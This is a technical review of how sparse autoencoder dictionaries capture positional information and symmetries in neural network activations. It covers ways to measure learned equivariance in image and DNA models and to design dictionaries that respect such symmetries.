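Language models represent several kinds of position. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens in Gemma 2 2B. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, it measured the rank correlation between the activations along each latent's direction and the distance from the start of the text, the last line break and the last full stop. It classed a latent as positional if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that followed position in the sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

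Adding a paragraph at the beginning of a text changes every later token's distance from the start of the text but not from the start of its own sentence. A latent for position within a sentence is therefore compatible with translation symmetry, while a latent for position in the whole text is not. Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on relative position, so a latent for position in the whole text needs a fixed reference point. The start of the text probably serves as one, as the border does in an image.

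*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how a model uses such a quantity. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Ten features in a 10-million-feature crosscoder tracked the number of characters since the last line break. One fired between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widened as the count grew. Six dimensions contained 95 per cent of the variation in the model's average activations across 150 different counts. Removing these dimensions had a large effect only when the next token was a line break, and substituting a different count changed where the model broke the line.

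Only some ordered quantities produce this kind of tiling. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for it in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found it for quantities the model can work out from the current token, but not for those it has to extract from meaning or work out by combining information from several positions.

### Position latents and repeated concepts

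The latents described so far encode position itself, and a dictionary without them would omit something the model uses. A latent for one concept at one position is a shifted copy, and it makes the dictionary longer without adding a concept. Moving patterns around can distinguish them:

| Latent | Pattern A, early | Pattern A, late | Pattern B, early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | Fires | Fires | Silent |
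| Early position | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Concept A at an early position | Fires | Silent | Silent |

The quantity to measure is the share of a latent's variance that depends on the combination of concept and position, because the share explained by position alone isn't enough. Suppose that 10 concepts occur equally often at each of 100 positions, and a latent fires on exactly one combination. Position alone explains 10 per cent of its variance and the concept alone explains 1 per cent. The other 89 per cent depends on the combination.

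It is also important to move the patterns deliberately instead of relying on natural data. A latent for sky fires mostly near the top of photographs because that is where sky usually appears, but it may respond just as strongly to sky at the bottom.

By this standard, the evidence for true position latents is good. Chughtai and Lau varied tokens and positions independently, and when Mannes and colleagues shuffled the contents of an image's patches, the row and column latents kept firing in the same bands. But Mannes and colleagues selected latents for high average activation at a position. A latent for fur in the top row would fire too rarely to be selected, so the remaining 3,800 or so latents could include many shifted copies. Gurnee and colleagues also report that some character-count features split by line width, which suggests that a dictionary can combine two positional quantities in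 one latent. None of these studies counts how many latents repeat a concept at different positions.

### Finding DNA motifs at any position

Motif discovery is a natural use for convolutional sparse coding, because a protein's binding site can occur almost anywhere in a stretch of DNA. Chu and Stormo (2023), in *Finding motifs using DNA images derived from sparse representations*, applied it directly to DNA sequences, so their dictionary describes the data and not a neural network's activations. They used 50 patterns, each a table of letter frequencies at eight positions, and gave every pattern two maps, one for each strand:

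s ≈ d₁ ∗ x₁ + d̃₁ ∗ y₁ + d₂ ∗ x₂ + d̃₂ ∗ y₂ + …

Here d̃ₘ is the reverse complement of dₘ. They obtained it by reversing the list of numbers in dₘ, which works because they wrote A as 1000, C as 0100, G as 0010 and T as 0001. For example, AC is 10000100. Reversing it gives 00100001, which is GT, the reverse complement of AC.

In a sequence of 100 letters, each pattern has 93 possible starting points on each strand, so the 50 patterns replace 9,300 entries in an ordinary dictionary. The maps record both position and strand, except that the two maps are interchangeable for a palindrome such as CACGTG.

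Many motifs are longer than eight letters or contain gaps, so Chu and Stormo added a second stage. They placed the maps for each sequence side by side as the columns of an image and learned 24 larger patterns from these images, with at most 32 occurrences per sequence. They then listed every set of three occurrences, recording the patterns and the distances between them but not where the set began. The same arrangement therefore counted as one candidate motif wherever it appeared.

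An SAE processes one activation vector at a time, so it can represent a whole motif with one latent only if the model has combined information about the motif's letters at a single position. Otherwise, it may need a latent for each part, like the position-specific neurons in Stiel's bacterial DNA model.

Chu and Stormo's method found pairs of binding sites for Oct4, a protein important in stem cells, with one to eight letters between the half-sites. For another protein, MAFF, it found a motif with a gap of more than 40 letters. Chu and Stormo checked the motifs by comparing how often they appeared in held-out sequences and in shuffled versions that preserved the counts of neighbouring letter pairs.

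This check doesn't rule out repeats. Several of the reported motifs lie inside longer patterns that match transposable elements, sequences that have copied themselves around the genome. Shuffling destroys such an element, so the element passes the check even if the protein recognises only a short part of it.

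## How can a learned symmetry be measured?

The data, the model trained on it, and the dictionary trained on the model's activations can each have a symmetry that the others lack. If a dictionary has a latent for a pattern but none for its mirror image, the data or the model may already have lacked the symmetry, or it may have been lost when the dictionary was trained.

| Data | Model | Latents match across the transformation | Likely explanation |
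|---|---|---|---|
| Not symmetric | Symmetric | Yes or no | The model confuses things that differ, such as a 6 and a 9 |
| Symmetric | Not symmetric | No | The model represents the versions differently, and the dictionary reflects this |
| Symmetric | Symmetric | No | The SAE missed some versions or divided them differently |
| Symmetric | Not symmetric | Yes | The latents detect each version, but the model doesn't use them as equivalents |

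### Testing the data

Data can be symmetric in two ways. Transformed inputs may be as common as the originals, as with images of galaxies at different angles. Or a transformation may leave the label unchanged even if it makes the input unusual, as when a photo of a dog is turned upside down.

*Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) gives statistical tests for both. The test for equally common inputs needs only a way to draw random transformations from the group and a measure of distance between distributions. If the symmetry holds, transforming each observation at random shouldn't change the distribution. The test for labels checks whether an image's label is independent of its orientation, given the orbit the image belongs to. The paper applies these tests to satellite measurements of the Earth's magnetic field and to particle physics.

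For SAEs, the earlier argument that transforming a best dictionary gives another best dictionary requires transformed inputs to be as common as the originals, but treating two latents as copies of one concept requires only that the transformation preserve meaning.

### Fitting a matrix to the model

The most direct test of a model is to fit the activation transformation matrix introduced earlier, here called M. Erdogan and Lucic also use M as a component of their equivariant SAEs. M represents one step of the transformation, such as a quarter turn, so M² represents a half turn. If g is the quarter turn and a(x) is the activation vector for image x, training minimises

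‖a(gᵖx) − Mᵖa(x)‖²

averaged over images and numbers of steps p. M starts as the identity matrix, which predicts no change. For groups with reflections, they fit a second matrix for the flip.

They report R², the share of the variance in the transformed activations that the prediction explains, and compare it with the score for the identity matrix. Some of their results for 90-degree rotations appeared earlier in rounded form, and the table gives all five:

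| Model | R², fitted M | R², M = identity | Share of the identity's error that M removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Small fully connected network, shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxy model | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood-cell model | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows why a high R² can be misleading. The galaxy model scores 0.942 mainly because its activations barely change when the image rotates. M predicts only about a third of the change that does occur. In the extreme case, a model that responded only to an image's total brightness would score 1 with M equal to the identity. In the two small networks, by contrast, the activations change a lot and M predicts almost all of the change.

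A representation can also have a low R² despite being equivariant, because M can only describe linear changes. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) built a representation that was exactly equivariant but included squared quantities, so no matrix could relate its values before and after a rotation. The best linear fits left an error of about 0.7, which a researcher could easily mistake for evidence against equivariance.

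M also may not satisfy the group's rules. Four quarter turns restore the image, so M⁴ should be the identity. Suppose a quarter turn changes some quantity in the activations partly at random, so that its new value has a correlation of 0.9 with the old one and the same spread. The best prediction for a single turn multiplies the old value by 0.9, and applying this four times leaves only 66 per cent of the original value. Erdogan and Lucic's loss includes the fourth power, which pushes M⁴ towards the identity, but only as a compromise with the other powers and only along directions that occur in the data. They note that methods that enforce a group's rules exactly don't scale well to activations with about 1,000 dimensions.

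The unconstrained matrix M can also overfit because it is so large. For a layer with 768 dimensions, it contains about 590,000 numbers. With fewer images than dimensions, some matrix will usually fit the results of a single rotation perfectly, even if the model has no symmetry. R² is therefore informative only on images that weren't used to fit M.

### The Lie derivative

Another approach is to transform the input slightly and measure how quickly the model departs from equivariance. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, rotate an image by a tiny angle, run the model, and rotate the output back by the same angle if it is image-like. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes with the angle, and it is zero for a perfectly equivariant model. Averaging its squared size and dividing by the number of outputs gives a single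 error score. The chain rule also lets us split the error into a contribution from each layer.

This breakdown pointed to aliasing as the main cause of error. A grid of pixels can't represent detail that is too fine for its spacing, so the detail appears as a false, coarser pattern. On a grid with eight samples, for example, a wave with six cycles looks the same as a wave with two cycles running the other way. When the image shifts, the false pattern moves by the wrong distance or even in the wrong direction. Activation functions and downsampling both cause aliasing, in convolutional networks and in transformers.

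Gruver and colleagues measured 410 image classifiers. More accurate models were more equivariant, and among equally accurate models, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over transformers. Larger models, more data and better training each reduced equivariance error by more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing. But the models were less equivariant on unfamiliar images, and the drop was larger for medical images than for everyday photographs. A general-purpose image model may therefore be less equivariant on microscope slides than on photographs.

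The Lie derivative needs a transformation that can be made arbitrarily small, so it can't test mirror reflection or reverse complementation. It also requires an assumption about how the output should change when the input is transformed. Schlesinger and colleagues applied it to networks that process sets of points, assuming that rotation should leave the features unchanged. A network with built-in rotation symmetry had the highest error, 0.9999, because its features were designed to rotate with the input. An untrained network had the lowest error, 0.25, because its features hardly responded to the input.

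### Comparing channels

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured symmetry one channel at a time. A channel is one detector applied across the whole image to produce a map of responses. To measure invariance, they rotated a channel's map for the original image and correlated it with the same channel's map for the rotated image. To measure equivariance, they compared the rotated map with every channel's map for the rotated image in that layer and took the highest correlation. A large gap between the two scores indicates that separate channels detect rotated versions of a pattern.

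They found this gap for rotation in the early and middle layers, which agrees with the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They found no gap for translation, so these networks didn't use different channels for different positions. Training on rotated digits had little effect on rotation equivariance before the last layers, even when the labels depended on orientation, but random cropping increased translation equivariance in the middle layers.

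Narrower networks were also more equivariant to translation, even though the method is biased towards wide layers, which have more channels and so more chances of a good match by luck. The result is more convincing because it goes against this bias, and it supports the paper's suggestion that networks learn equivariant features when they need to use limited capacity efficiently.

Convolutional networks scored higher than transformers in the intermediate layers, but Gruver and colleagues found no such advantage in the final outputs. Both results can be true, because a model can lack symmetry in its intermediate layers and still produce symmetric outputs. Comparing single channels may also underestimate the symmetry of transformers, because their rotated copies of a feature can lie along any directions in the residual stream.

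### Comparing whole layers

*SEIS*, a measure by Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), gives separate scores for equivariance and invariance without assuming how the activations should change. It treats each location in the image as a variable and each channel's response to each image as an observation. It then finds the combinations of locations before and after the transformation whose values are most strongly correlated. The equivariance score is the average of these correlations. The invariance score also requires the combinations to use the same locations before and after.

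In a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, equivariance fell from about 0.95 in the early layers to 0.45 in the deepest, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to about 0.3. Training on randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled images raised the deepest layer's equivariance to 0.62 and its invariance to 0.41. A network can therefore become less sensitive to a transformation while retaining more information about it. In a vision transformer, invariance stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout.

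SEIS can miss equivariance that involves symmetry copies, because it pairs each channel's response to the original image with the same channel's response to the transformed one. If a quarter turn moves a curve's signal from one channel to another, the pairing fails. Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed that the equivariance score drops in networks designed so that rotation mixes the channels, even though these networks lose no information.

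Their own measure avoids this problem by using centred kernel alignment (CKA). They calculate how similar the model's activations are for each pair of inputs, do the same for the transformed inputs, and compare the two tables of similarities. If the transformation acts on the activations by an orthogonal map, the tables match and CKA equals 1. On the same sets of points, 1 − CKA was zero for the network with built-in symmetry, 0.009 for an ordinary network trained on rotated data, 0.042 for one trained without rotations and 0.46 for an untrained one.

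A CKA below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a CKA of 1 doesn't prove it, because CKA doesn't measure whether the transformations combine according to the group's rules. Invariant activations also score 1, so measuring how much the activations change still requires a comparison like the identity baseline for M.

*Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model's outputs are symmetric, its layers are too, under one main condition. Any two sets of weights that compute the same function must differ only by changes that cancel between layers, such as reordering the neurons. Each layer is then equivariant once inactive neurons are removed, and in many networks the symmetry acts by reordering and rescaling neurons. Mathematicians have proved that the condition holds for several activation functions,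 but it remains an open problem for ReLU. The theorem covers only exact symmetry, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier finding that DINO's outputs changed little under a flip even though its filters lacked mirror-image counterparts.

### Matching latents across a transformation

For the dictionary, the search for strand pairs described earlier for DNA extends to any transformation. It resembles the channel matching of Bruintjes and colleagues, with latents in place of channels:

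1. Run each input x and its transformed version gx through the model and the SAE, pairing positions that show the same part of the input.
2. Correlate every latent's activation zᵢ(x) with every latent's activation zⱼ(gx).
3. As with DNA, classify a latent that best matches itself as invariant, and two latents that best match each other as a pair. A quarter turn isn't its own inverse, so there follow the best matches from latent to latent until they return to the start. A latent for the letter F should belong to a cycle of four and one for the letter Z to a cycle of two.
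4. Shuffle the pairs, so that each original input is matched with the transformed version of some other input, and repeat the calculation. Classify a latent as unmatched if its best correlation is no higher than the shuffled data typically produce.
5. Confirm the matches on new inputs.

The threshold in step 4 should depend on how often a latent fires. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and each fires on 3 of 10,000 inputs. Even if they all fire at random, a given latent will coincide once with about 15 others, and each coincidence produces a correlation of about 0.33. For a latent that fires on a tenth of the inputs, a correlation that high would be strong evidence against chance.

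Shuffling removes only accidental matches, so properties such as brightness in images or GC content in DNA still need controls specific to the data.

### What training seeds do to the test

A latent may have no match simply because the SAE didn't happen to learn one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired latents across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two seeds shared 42 per cent of their latents for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

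Suppose a model treats a pattern and its mirror image as equivalent, and an SAE has a 42 per cent chance of learning a latent for each, independently of the other. Then 58 per cent of the latents it learns will have no mirror-image partner, even though the model is perfectly symmetric.

The match rate between seeds is a natural benchmark for the symmetry test. The transformed version of a best dictionary is equally good, so a different seed could just as easily have led to it. Comparing a dictionary with its transformed version is therefore much like comparing dictionaries from two seeds, and we shouldn't expect many more matches. If 40 per cent of latents match under a flip and 42 per cent match between seeds by the same criterion, the unmatched latents are poor evidence against symmetry. If only 10 per cent matched under the flip, the difference would need an explanation other than variation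 between seeds.

The type of SAE affects this benchmark. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more between seeds than TopK SAEs, and that larger dictionaries agreed less. Longer training increased agreement. The amount of data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2 per cent of latents had a strict match, compared with 29 per cent with 50 million tokens. An SAE trained on a small scientific dataset could therefore reconstruct activations well and still fail the matching test for lack of data.

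Latents that vary between seeds can still have reproducible structure. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, under a looser criterion than Paulo and Belrose used. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable ones fired less often and contributed little to reconstruction, but together they occupied similar subspaces in every SAE. The SAEs apparently divided the same region of activation space differently.

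A rotating pattern can produce this ambiguity within a single dictionary. If ten latents are evenly spaced around a circle, a quarter turn moves each one halfway between two others, so none has a unique partner even though the rotated latents still cover the circle evenly.

One remedy is to compare subspaces instead of latents, by checking whether M maps the space spanned by the unmatched latents onto itself. This test needs a control, because the unstable latents in GPT-2 had an effective dimension about 60 per cent that of the activation space, and two random subspaces of that size would also overlap heavily.

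### When two latents count as the same

The matching test compares when latents fire, but we could also compare their directions or their effects on the model. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that these comparisons can give opposite results. Two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, or perpendicular directions but always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly.

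For symmetry copies, each comparison has to include the transformation:

| Comparison | What to measure for latents i and j |
|---|---|
| Activation | Correlation between zᵢ(x) and zⱼ(gx) |
| Direction | Cosine between Mdᵢ and dⱼ |
| Effect | Similarity between the output change from deleting i on x and that from deleting j on gx |

If the output should transform with the input, as in image segmentation, the two changes have to be aligned before they are compared. Comparing directions is quick, but errors in M make it less accurate. Comparing effects takes the most computation but comes closest to testing whether the model uses the latents as equivalents.

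Splitting by meaning also causes problems. Suppose the SAE has one latent for a pattern facing left but two for the same pattern facing right, each covering half the cases. Suvorikova and colleagues show that, if the activations are otherwise equal, the similarity in firing between a whole latent and one of its parts is the square root of that part's share of the squared activation. This is 0.71 for halves and 0.5 for quarters. With a cutoff of 0.7, halves would narrowly count as matches but quarters would not. A one-to-one pairing would leave one of the halves unmatched.

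They address this with optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each latent has a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total squared activation, and the method can divide that weight among several latents in the other dictionary. In one example from a small model trained on children's stories, a latent in each dictionary responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75 per cent of one latent's weight to the other, but this made up only 54.76 per cent of the other's weight. Running the same SAE on original and transformed inputs would allow a similar analysis of symmetry, in which one left-facing latent could match two right-facing ones.

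The result would still depend on the inputs, because the same SAEs differed slightly more from one another on stories about families than on stories about animals. In larger dictionaries, a group of rare, weakly active latents accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the mismatch between seeds but only about 10 per cent of the total squared activation. Counting every latent equally could therefore make a dictionary look much less symmetric than it is for most of the activity it describes, so the match rate is worth reporting both by number of latents and by squared activation.

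## How can a dictionary be built to respect a symmetry?

Researchers can account for a symmetry in an SAE by adding transformed inputs to the training data, grouping the latents after training, building the dictionary from transformed copies of a few directions, or training latents whose activations stay the same when the input is transformed. The table compares these designs for a layer with 256 dimensions and 2,048 patterns, each with four orientations. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) used these sizes in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*, the first version of their work on equivariant SAEs. The counts exclude offsets.

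| Design | Training inputs | Objective | Numbers to learn | Assumption about the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed data | Every version of each input | Ordinary SAE loss | 4.2 million | None |
| Grouping afterwards | Every version, then matched pairs | Ordinary SAE loss, then a search for matches | 4.2 million and a list of groups | Latents for different versions correspond |
| Exact dictionary | Inputs in any orientation | Reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty | 0.5 million | Known matrices describe every transformation exactly |
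| Invariant latents and M | A canonical version of each input and its transformed versions | Reconstruction of the canonical activations, and a separate loss for M | 1.8 million | One fitted matrix roughly describes the transformation |

Hindupur and colleagues argue that every SAE architecture encodes assumptions about how concepts are structured, and that these assumptions affect which concepts it can recover. A built-in symmetry is another such assumption, so each design can hide something about the model.

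### Adding transformed data

The simplest approach is to run every version of each input through the model and train an ordinary SAE on all the activations. This makes the versions equally common, so the SAE no longer misses a sideways pattern just because the original data rarely contained one. However, the SAE doesn't link the latents for different versions, so the dictionary still needs up to four times as many latents for quarter turns.

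This approach does not always work for neural networks. Zhou, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) report in *Towards a Better Understanding of Reverse-Complement Equivariance for Deep Learning Models* that standard DNA networks can make very different predictions for the two strands even when their training data include both.

Added data can also hide how the model normally behaves. InceptionV1 was trained on mostly upright photographs, so an SAE trained on all rotations uses part of its dictionary to represent activations that the model rarely produces in normal use.

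### Grouping latents after training

The matching test described earlier can also produce a simpler dictionary. A researcher matches the latents for a pattern's four orientations and gives the group one label. The highest activation in the group shows how strongly the pattern is present, and the latent that produced it shows the orientation. The original dictionary doesn't change, so the researcher can undo a bad match.

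Grouping can't supply copies the SAE never learned, so many latents may stay ungrouped. A shared label can also hide a real difference in meaning, as with a DNA site and its reverse complement when the protein binds RNA. Group crosscoders make the matching easier, but their decoder grows with the size of the symmetry group. With 2,048 latents, a crosscoder for this layer would have 2.6 million weights for four rotations and 17 million for 32 transformations.

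### Dictionaries made of transformed copies

An exact design requires every entry in the dictionary to be a transformed copy of one of a few base directions, called generators. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) describes the same construction for neural networks, which can make rotated or reverse-complement copies of one basic filter. Soh (2020), in *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning*, applied it to sparse dictionaries by writing each data vector y as

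y ≈ Z₁d₁ + Z₂d₂ + …

Here d₁ and d₂ are generators, and each Z is a matrix that combines transformations. If R is a quarter turn and I is the identity, then Z₁ = I + 3R adds an upright copy of d₁ with strength 1 and a sideways copy with strength 3. Training minimises

½‖y − (Z₁d₁ + Z₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(‖Z₁‖ + ‖Z₂‖ + …)

where ‖Z‖ is the smallest total weight that the group's matrices need to produce Z. In the example it is 1 + 3 = 4, the same as the L1 penalty in a dictionary that lists all the copies separately.

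The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds the generators fixed and finds the best Z matrices for each data vector. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. It then holds the Z matrices fixed, updates the generators by least squares, and rescales them to length 1. The algorithm doesn't have to list the transformed copies of the generators, so it also works for continuous groups. Convolutional dictionaries are the special case in which the transformations are shifts by whole steps.

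Soh tested this case on vectors of 30 numbers, made from three generators and all their shifts. The symmetric method had to learn only the three generators, or 90 numbers, and it recovered them from 1,000 vectors with an error of about 0.05. An ordinary dictionary had to learn 90 separate directions, or 2,700 numbers. Its error was about 0.2 with the same 1,000 vectors and about 0.1 with 10,000.

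In a second test, Soh trained both dictionaries on heartbeat recordings whose peaks all fell in the first 10 of 31 positions. The ordinary dictionary learned no later peaks, while the symmetric one contained them automatically. When Soh used the dictionaries to fill in missing parts of recordings, the average relative squared error was 0.079 for the symmetric dictionary and 350 for the ordinary one.

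A dictionary that respects a symmetry exactly contains every version of a pattern, whether or not the data do, so its contents are not evidence that the data are symmetric. Researchers have to check which entries ever become active.

Soh's method needs an explicit matrix for each transformation and a practical way to compute the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues show how to build the matrices for data that are functions on the group itself, such as brightness at each angle around a circle. They write the function as a sum of waves, where the k-th wave repeats k times per turn. Rotating the circle by an angle φ shifts the phase of the k-th wave by kφ without mixing it with the others. Rotations in three dimensions mix components, but only within separate small blocks.

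Dropping the fastest waves leaves a finite list of numbers. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the dictionary learned from this list approaches the continuous one as the list grows. The penalty can be computed exactly for rotations in a plane, but Ghosh and colleagues had to approximate it for rotations in three dimensions. Continuous symmetry is also slow to compute. In Soh's heartbeat experiments, one iteration took 280 seconds with continuous shifts and 2.2 seconds with whole-step shifts.

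A symmetric dictionary doesn't guarantee symmetric activations, because the procedure that computes the activations could still favour one orientation. Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen (2023), in *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding*, address this part of the problem. They write an image as

image ≈ z(g₁)g₁d + z(g₂)g₂d + …

so each activation z(g) carries the label of the transformation that produced its copy of d. To find the activations, they start with all of them at zero and update them repeatedly. Each copy gains activation if it matches the image and loses activation if other active copies overlap with it. The overlap between two copies depends only on the transformation that turns one into the other. A group of 32 transformations therefore needs 32 stored overlaps, where an unstructured dictionary of that size would need a table of 1,024.

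They prove that transforming the image only relabels the activations. The relabeled solution for the original image satisfies the update equations for the transformed image. Those equations have only one solution from a given starting point, so the relabeled solution must be the solution for the transformed image. The proof requires transformations that preserve distances, such as rotations and shifts, so it doesn't cover enlargement. The demonstration used artificial scenes that were built from a specified dictionary and then shifted, so it tested how the method finds activations, not whether training would learn the right patterns.

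### Why exact designs need a known action

These methods all rely on knowing in advance how a transformation acts on the data. A quarter turn moves each pixel of an image to a known place, so a researcher can write down its matrix without looking at any images. No such rule is known in advance for an ordinary network's activations. A researcher can fit M, but M only approximates the change and may not satisfy the group's rules, in which case transforming the copies keeps producing new ones. Erdogan and Lucic say they don't use an exact dictionary because nobody knows beforehand how equivariant a model's activations are.

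Some methods learn the transformation along with the patterns. *Disentangling images with Lie group transformations and sparse coding* (2023) learns both from unlabeled images. Erdogan and Lucic considered a related method that first maps the data into a space where the symmetry acts linearly. They decided against it because that space would be one step further from the activations they wanted to interpret.

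A model's designer can supply the missing rule. In *Caduceus*, Schiff, Kao and colleagues (2024) built a DNA language model that splits each layer's channels into two halves. The layer processes one half directly. It reverses the order of positions and channels in the other half, applies the same weights, and reverses the result back. They prove that reverse complementing the input then reverses the order of positions and channels in every layer. If the model represents a motif as (2, 0, 1, 5) at one position, it represents the reverse complement as (5, 1, 0, 2) at the mirrored position.

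For this model, M is a known reordering, so an exact dictionary needs no fitted matrix. Schiff and colleagues also trained a version without the built-in symmetry. It learned from both strands, and they averaged its results for the two at the end. The averaging makes the final prediction symmetric but provides no rule for the activations inside the model.

A DNA model can respect reverse complementation in ways other than the reordering in *Caduceus*. *Reverse-Complement Equivariant Networks for DNA Sequences* (Mallet and Vert, 2021) characterised all linear layers that are equivariant to reverse complementation and found designs that earlier models had not used. Anyone building an exact dictionary for a symmetric DNA model therefore has to work out the rule from that model's architecture.

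### Equivariant SAEs

The design by Erdogan and Lucic allows the model's symmetry to be approximate. An SAE identifies the patterns regardless of orientation, and M restores the orientation afterwards. They first choose a canonical input x from each orbit. For a group generated by one transformation g, such as a quarter turn, every other version is gᵖx for some number of steps p. The SAE then works as follows:

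1. The model processes gᵖx and produces the activation vector a(gᵖx).
2. A two-layer encoder E turns this vector into latents. In the first version of the design, a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units feeds 2,048 TopK latents.
3. A linear decoder D turns the latents into an approximation of a(x), the activations for the canonical input.
4. Multiplying this approximation by Mᵖ gives an approximation of a(gᵖx).

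For an image of a sideways F, the latents represent "F", the decoder produces the activations for an upright F, and M transforms these into the activations for the sideways F.

Erdogan and Lucic added the hidden layer after observing that a linear encoder may fail to become invariant. For example, suppose a pattern's four orientations have directions that point up, right, down and left in a plane. These directions add up to zero, so a linear unit's responses to them, before any offset, also add up to zero. An invariant unit must respond equally to all four, so each response would have to be zero and the unit wouldn't detect the pattern. A hidden layer can detect each orientation separately and combine the results.

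The symmetry copies may therefore reappear, unlabeled, in the hidden layer. A more powerful encoder could also compute a property that the model never represents as a direction. Erdogan and Lucic say it is an open question how the encoder affects the kinds of features found.

The first version of the design trains the SAE with a canonical loss:

canonical loss = ‖a(x) − D(E(a(gᵖx)))‖²

The revised version compares this with two alternatives, which one can write as

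latent-invariance loss = ‖a(x) − D(E(a(x)))‖² + λ‖E(a(gᵖx)) − E(a(x))‖²

output-invariance loss = ‖a(x) − D(E(a(x)))‖² + λ‖D(E(a(gᵖx))) − D(E(a(x)))‖²

Training averages each loss over inputs x and steps p, and the experiments set λ to 1. The canonical and output-invariance losses update both the encoder and the decoder. The second term of the latent-invariance loss doesn't contain D, so it updates only the encoder. None of the three losses updates M, which is trained with the loss used earlier to measure a model's symmetry. Researchers can train M and the SAE in either order, or on different datasets.

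The canonical and output-invariance losses are closely related, and with λ = 1 the canonical loss is never more than twice the output-invariance loss. Both allow two versions of an input to activate different latents, as long as the decoder's output is the same. The latent-invariance loss penalises differences in the activations directly, but it can shrink without the latents becoming any more invariant. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cuts the invariance term to a quarter. Fixing the length of the decoder directions prevents this rescaling.

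The number of weights doesn't grow with the size of the group. In the first version, the encoder, decoder and M together have about 1.8 million weights, whether the group has four rotations or 16. An ordinary SAE with a separate latent for each rotation of 2,048 patterns would have 4.2 million weights for four rotations and 17 million for 16.

M also helps researchers interpret the dictionary. If Mdᵢ nearly equals dᵢ, the model represents that pattern the same way in every orientation. If the two differ, Mdᵢ, M²dᵢ and so on are the directions for the other orientations, and they can be inspected without a separate latent for each.

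M limits how accurate the final reconstruction can be, so in the blood-cell model even a perfect SAE would leave about 12 per cent of the variance unexplained. An asymmetry the model has learned ends up in this error rather than in a latent.

The latents contain no information about orientation, by design. Only step 4 restores it, through the number p, which the researcher knows because they rotated the image. Any test that reads orientation from the final reconstruction therefore partly measures p. For a new image in an unknown orientation, one could try every power of M and keep the one whose reconstruction best matches the model's activations.

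### One direction for both strands

For DNA, M can instead generate the second half of each strand pair. A tied two-strand dictionary stores one direction dᵢ for each motif and reconstructs an activation vector as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + y₁Md₁ + z₂d₂ + y₂Md₂ + …

If d₁ is the direction for AGATAA, then AGATAA activates z₁ and TTATCT activates y₁. One label covers both, and the two latents still distinguish the strands, unlike the latents of an equivariant SAE. The encoder can also share weights by computing zᵢ from the activation vector and yᵢ from M times that vector.

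The table shows the decoder's size for the earlier example of 1,000 motifs, 200 of them palindromic. It assumes a 256-dimensional layer, the size implied by *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, which uses 8,192 latents, 32 times the layer's width.

| | Separate directions | Tied, fitted M | Tied, known M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions to store and label | 1,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
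| Numbers in the directions | 460,800 | 256,000 | 256,000 |
| Numbers in M | 0 | 65,536 | 0 |
| Total | 460,800 | 321,536 | 256,000 |

Tying reduces the number of parameters by 30 per cent with a fitted matrix M and by 44 per cent with a known one. A fitted M has as many parameters as 256 directions, so tying with a fitted M reduces the total only if more than 256 motifs are not palindromic. The design suits models that use context from both sides, but not left-to-right models such as HyenaDNA, which have no such matrix.

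For a palindrome such as CACGTG, Md should equal d, so the dictionary would contain the same direction twice and the SAE could divide the activation between z and y arbitrarily. The remedy is to remove y whenever the cosine between d and Md exceeds a threshold, and to replace d with the direction halfway between them. With a threshold of 0.95, this loses at most 2.5 per cent of the variance, by the earlier formula for merged copies. Whether the motif is a palindrome has to be checked from its sequence, because a model that ignores strand would also produce a high cosine for AGATAA, which is not a palindrome.

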